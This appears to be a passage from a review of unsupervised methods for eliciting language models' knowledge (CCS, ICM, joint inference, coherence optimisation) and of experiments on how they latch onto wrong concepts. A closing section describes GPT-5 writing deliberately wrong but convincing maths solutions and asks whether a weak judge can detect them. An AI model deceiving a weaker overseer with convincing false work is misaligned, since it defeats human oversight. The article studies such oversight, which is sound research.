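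Experiments show that CCS can settle on the wrong feature. The main ones used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest reduced accuracy on whether a review was positive to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS runs, which differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

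A more realistic distraction was a character's opinion. The prompts introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and then gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. CCS and the simpler methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the classifier might not represent what Alice thinks, since it could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in her opinion.

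In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice correctly classifying texts by topic, except that she always answered wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't give her opinion of the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answers that Alice would have given, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers here.

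Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have a similar problem. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more logical rules may not distinguish any of them from the truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a partial remedy of grouping similar pairs and subtracting each group's average. If the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form separate groups, this removes the difference between them. The method helps only with distractions that produce such groups.

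### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* replaces the search for one direction with a search over whole sets of labels. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), relies on in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A good set of labels is one in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score for this, called mutual predictability, is

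P(D) = Σ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples )

where D is the set of labelled examples and yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ.

The paper illustrates this with four statements, such as "honesty is more harmless than lying". Two compare lying with honesty, in both directions, and two compare hacking a program's tests with writing correct code. The probabilities in this table are invented.

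| Labelled more harmless | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| Lying and hacking the tests | 0.6 | −2.04 |
| Honesty and hacking the tests | 0.2 | −6.44 |

The last row scores badly because no familiar concept combines honesty with hacking the tests. The second row is internally consistent, since it would be correct if "harmless" meant "harmful". It scores lower than the first row only because the model learned from human text what "harmless" means.

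Giving every statement the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. The researchers therefore add simple rules, for example that A can't be better than B while B is better than A, or that two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right. The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search for a high score goes like this:

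1. Give eight random examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled. It may be one that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Let the model choose its label, with all the other labelled examples in the prompt.
4. If the label contradicts another one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the best.
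5. Accept the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount Δ, accept it with probability exp(−Δ/T), and return to step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at T = 10 and a 0.7% chance at T = 1. Early on, the search can therefore escape a poor set of labels. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark dropped only moderately.

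### How well the labels worked

The researchers used ICM to label training examples, fine-tuned Llama 3 models on those labels, and tested the models on new examples.

| Benchmark | Trained on correct or human labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, on topics with common misconceptions? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
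| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blog posts: which of these two did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

Each Alpaca training label in the first column was one crowd worker's opinion, so some were wrong. The other benchmarks used the correct answers.

Training on ICM's labels also worked better than training on equally accurate labels with random mistakes. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own version of the concept. That helps when this version is close to the intended one, but it also means ICM's mistakes may follow a pattern, which training would reinforce.

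The largest experiment trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet model. A variant of ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. Because the responses could be long, this variant fine-tuned the model on most of the labels instead of putting examples in the prompt. It then used the model to relabel the rest, and repeated this for each part of the data. The labels were used to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. The assistant was then trained to get high scores from the reward model over 250,000 attempts at maths, coding and other tasks.

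The researchers compared the ICM assistant with one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two scored equally well on average, though the ICM assistant was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. It also learned up to 2.5 times as fast. However, a Claude 4 Opus reward model gave the scores, so the result shows only that the two assistants matched by that model's standard. In an earlier version of the experiment, Anthropic trained an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and another of its models rated that assistant above its human-supervised counterpart.

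ICM did no better than chance when the researchers chose a preference the model had no reason to guess. They made pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked only which poem was better. The model could surely detect the word "sun", but mentioning the sun is not part of its concept of a good poem.

### Answering all the questions together

The joint inference method by Gadetsky and colleagues uses nearly the same principle. The joint probability that it maximises is

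p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) × p(y₃ | x₃, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) × …

Each answer depends only on the ones before it, whereas in ICM each answer depends on all the others. Correct answers shouldn't depend on the order of the questions, so the method averages over many random orders.

One version fine-tunes a copy of the model so that its answers have a higher joint probability. Another needs no access to the model's weights. The model first answers each question alone. In each later round, the prompt for each question includes other questions with their answers from the previous round. The table shows average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on 13 language datasets.

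| Method | Without labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 60.1% | – |
| Examples in the prompt | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.1% | 90.1% |

On GSM8K, where the model had to solve the problems itself, the prompting version raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math, a language model specialised for mathematics, from 52.2% to 91.4%. Giving the model correctly solved examples instead raised it to 89.9%. The method also worked on images, where fine-tuning without labels raised a vision-language model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.2% to 96.0%.

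The gap between fine-tuning with and without labels is much larger on some tasks than on average. On TREC, a question-classification dataset, the model scored 61.9% without labels and 93.7% with them. On questions about numbers in photographs, the scores were 42.3% and 85.4%. Gadetsky and colleagues say that the method can help only if the model would also do better with correctly labelled examples in its prompt.

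Joint inference also starts with much more information than HUME and TURTLE, which receive only the number of classes. The model receives the possible answers as words, such as "positive" and "negative", and those words already indicate a human concept.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Part of ICM's success comes from the format of the prompts. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, 2026) put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. Depending on the benchmark, this alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model what the questions look like and which words count as answers.

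They then combined two parts of ICM, repeatedly using the model's answers as examples and removing contradictions. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap without searching for the most mutually predictable labels. It also needed much less computation. ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four H200 graphics processors, because each attempt involves checking every label found so far.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. They used the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, but accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Without correct labels to measure accuracy, users could not tell when to stop the search.

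They also found that the correct answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. The consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are false, so the rule requires them to be labelled either all true or all false. Someone who knows that London is a capital can then label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about it. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA was therefore obtained with some information from the correct labels, though this flaw doesn't affect the other benchmarks.

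The comparison with correct labels also depends on the amount of data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about ten percentage points. Their own label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55%. They didn't test ICM at this size. They suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while the label-free methods only bring out what it has already learned.

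### Why coherent answers might be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

which is the logarithm of their joint probability. ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative.

In the paper's example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The rest never have mayonnaise, and 17.5% of people choose each of the four other combinations. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each of the two alternatives. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the others. Answering the questions together can therefore give different answers from answering them one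 at a time.

A set of answers with coherence χ takes about −χ bits to write down in the most efficient code based on the model's probabilities. Coherent answers are therefore simple in a precise sense, and the preference for them is a form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions. Suppose we know the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on those N by at most

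√[ ( −2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ) ) / 2N ]

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, this is about 23 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 50 bits, and 45 points for one that takes 200.

ICM is given no correct answers for the task, so on this theory the supervision comes from pretraining, which has already shaped the model's probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee is best when those probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available. They note that their result concerns a lower bound on accuracy, and that they haven't compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation in practice.

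Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence alone, with no term for known answers, works when the number of unlabelled questions is comparable to the number of relevant answered examples in the earlier training. If the new questions are mostly unrelated to that training, coherence can lead to arbitrarily inaccurate answers.

Too much optimisation can also reduce accuracy. The researchers applied their own search to 100 maths problems at a time, using a model with 1 billion weights. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but it averaged 45.9% at the best round of each run, which usually came about halfway through. Stopping at the best round requires a way to measure accuracy, which a method without labels lacks.

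One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining makes most such theories improbable, because they contradict so much other text. This is a good reply for subjects that people have written about widely and accurately, but it is much weaker where most of the text repeats the same mistake or where nobody has written the correct answer.

### When another concept is more prominent

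Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several of these methods on data designed to be less favourable to them in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Fabien Roger worked on both this paper and ICM. The team used Llama 3.1 models and replaced ICM with a method that takes less compute, in which the model's own answers are reused as examples.

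The researchers first added distractions to maths solutions. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They think a character's agreement is more salient to the model, so an unsupervised method is more likely to find it.

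A second test used statements by politicians and others that people had labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better. Both are human concepts, but the wording of the question wasn't enough to select the one it asked about.

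The methods also performed poorly when one category was rare. In one test, they had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing unlabelled examples that were at least 99% safe. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing gives 50%. No method that relied on the unlabelled examples exceeded 75%. A classifier trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87% with the 70-billion-weight model, but 67% with the smaller one.

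The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but the methods were about equally confident about both.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies: combining many classifiers found without labels, in the hope that some of them track the right concept, and adding labelled examples from an easier task. Both helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. The models were fairly small and answered without intermediate reasoning under every method, so the exact scores may not carry over to stronger systems.

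### Questions that people cannot judge

These methods would be most useful where people can't provide reliable labels, such as when checking a proof that nobody understands. But in those cases, people also can't check whether the labels these methods produce match the intended concept. The table shows three concepts that could each produce a coherent set of labels.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Would convince an expert? |
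|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | yes | yes | yes |
| People use only 10% of their brains | no | yes | no |
| A proof with an error too subtle for any expert to find | no | no opinion | yes |

Ordinary facts can't distinguish what is true from what most people believe or what would convince an expert. Common misconceptions separate truth from popular belief, so a benchmark such as TruthfulQA can rule out labels that only match popular belief. But "true" and "would convince an expert" agree on every statement that experts can judge correctly, so no test made of such statements can separate them. Labels for easier questions don't help either, because both concepts fit them. The animals on grass posed the same problem, but a picture of a dog on a road could resolve it, and nobody has an equivalent test case here.

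Moral and political questions may not have a single intended set of labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, uses ICM to look for moral reasoning in pretrained models. A thesis from George Washington University, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment*, uses it to construct separate examples for groups that prefer different answers to survey questions. If several groups can each have a coherent set of answers, we can't use coherence to choose between those sets.

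Some tests can still expose a wrong concept. Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding a distraction unrelated to the truth, then measuring how well the labels match each. They also show that harmless changes to the prompt can alter the results, which shouldn't happen if a method has found truth. Canavan and colleagues recommend data with the same difficulties as the intended use, such as rare categories and questions without answers. Such tests cover only the rival concepts somebody thought of, and a method that passes them may still fail in use without anyone noticing.

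Coherence between answers may reveal some deception. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, and also solutions that were meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion weights gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read them one at a time. But when it read several solutions to related problems together, the honest ones made each other more predictable than the deceptive ones did. A weak judge can therefore get useful evidence from work it doesn't understand. It is unknown whether this would hold for a system that had learned to deceive consistently, since GPT-5 wrote wrong solutions only because the prompt asked for them.

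Another approach uses questions that have known answers but that people answer badly. The blog posts are an example, because the bloggers had stated their gender. People guessed correctly for about 60% of the pairs, while the model trained on ICM's labels was right for 79.7%, so those labels can't simply have copied what people would guess. But when Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test, the model's direct answers were already right about 75% of the time, and adding many correctly labelled examples to the prompt raised this only to about 78%. The intended concept was already the easiest for the model to find, so we can learn little from this test about cases where a rival concept is more prominent.
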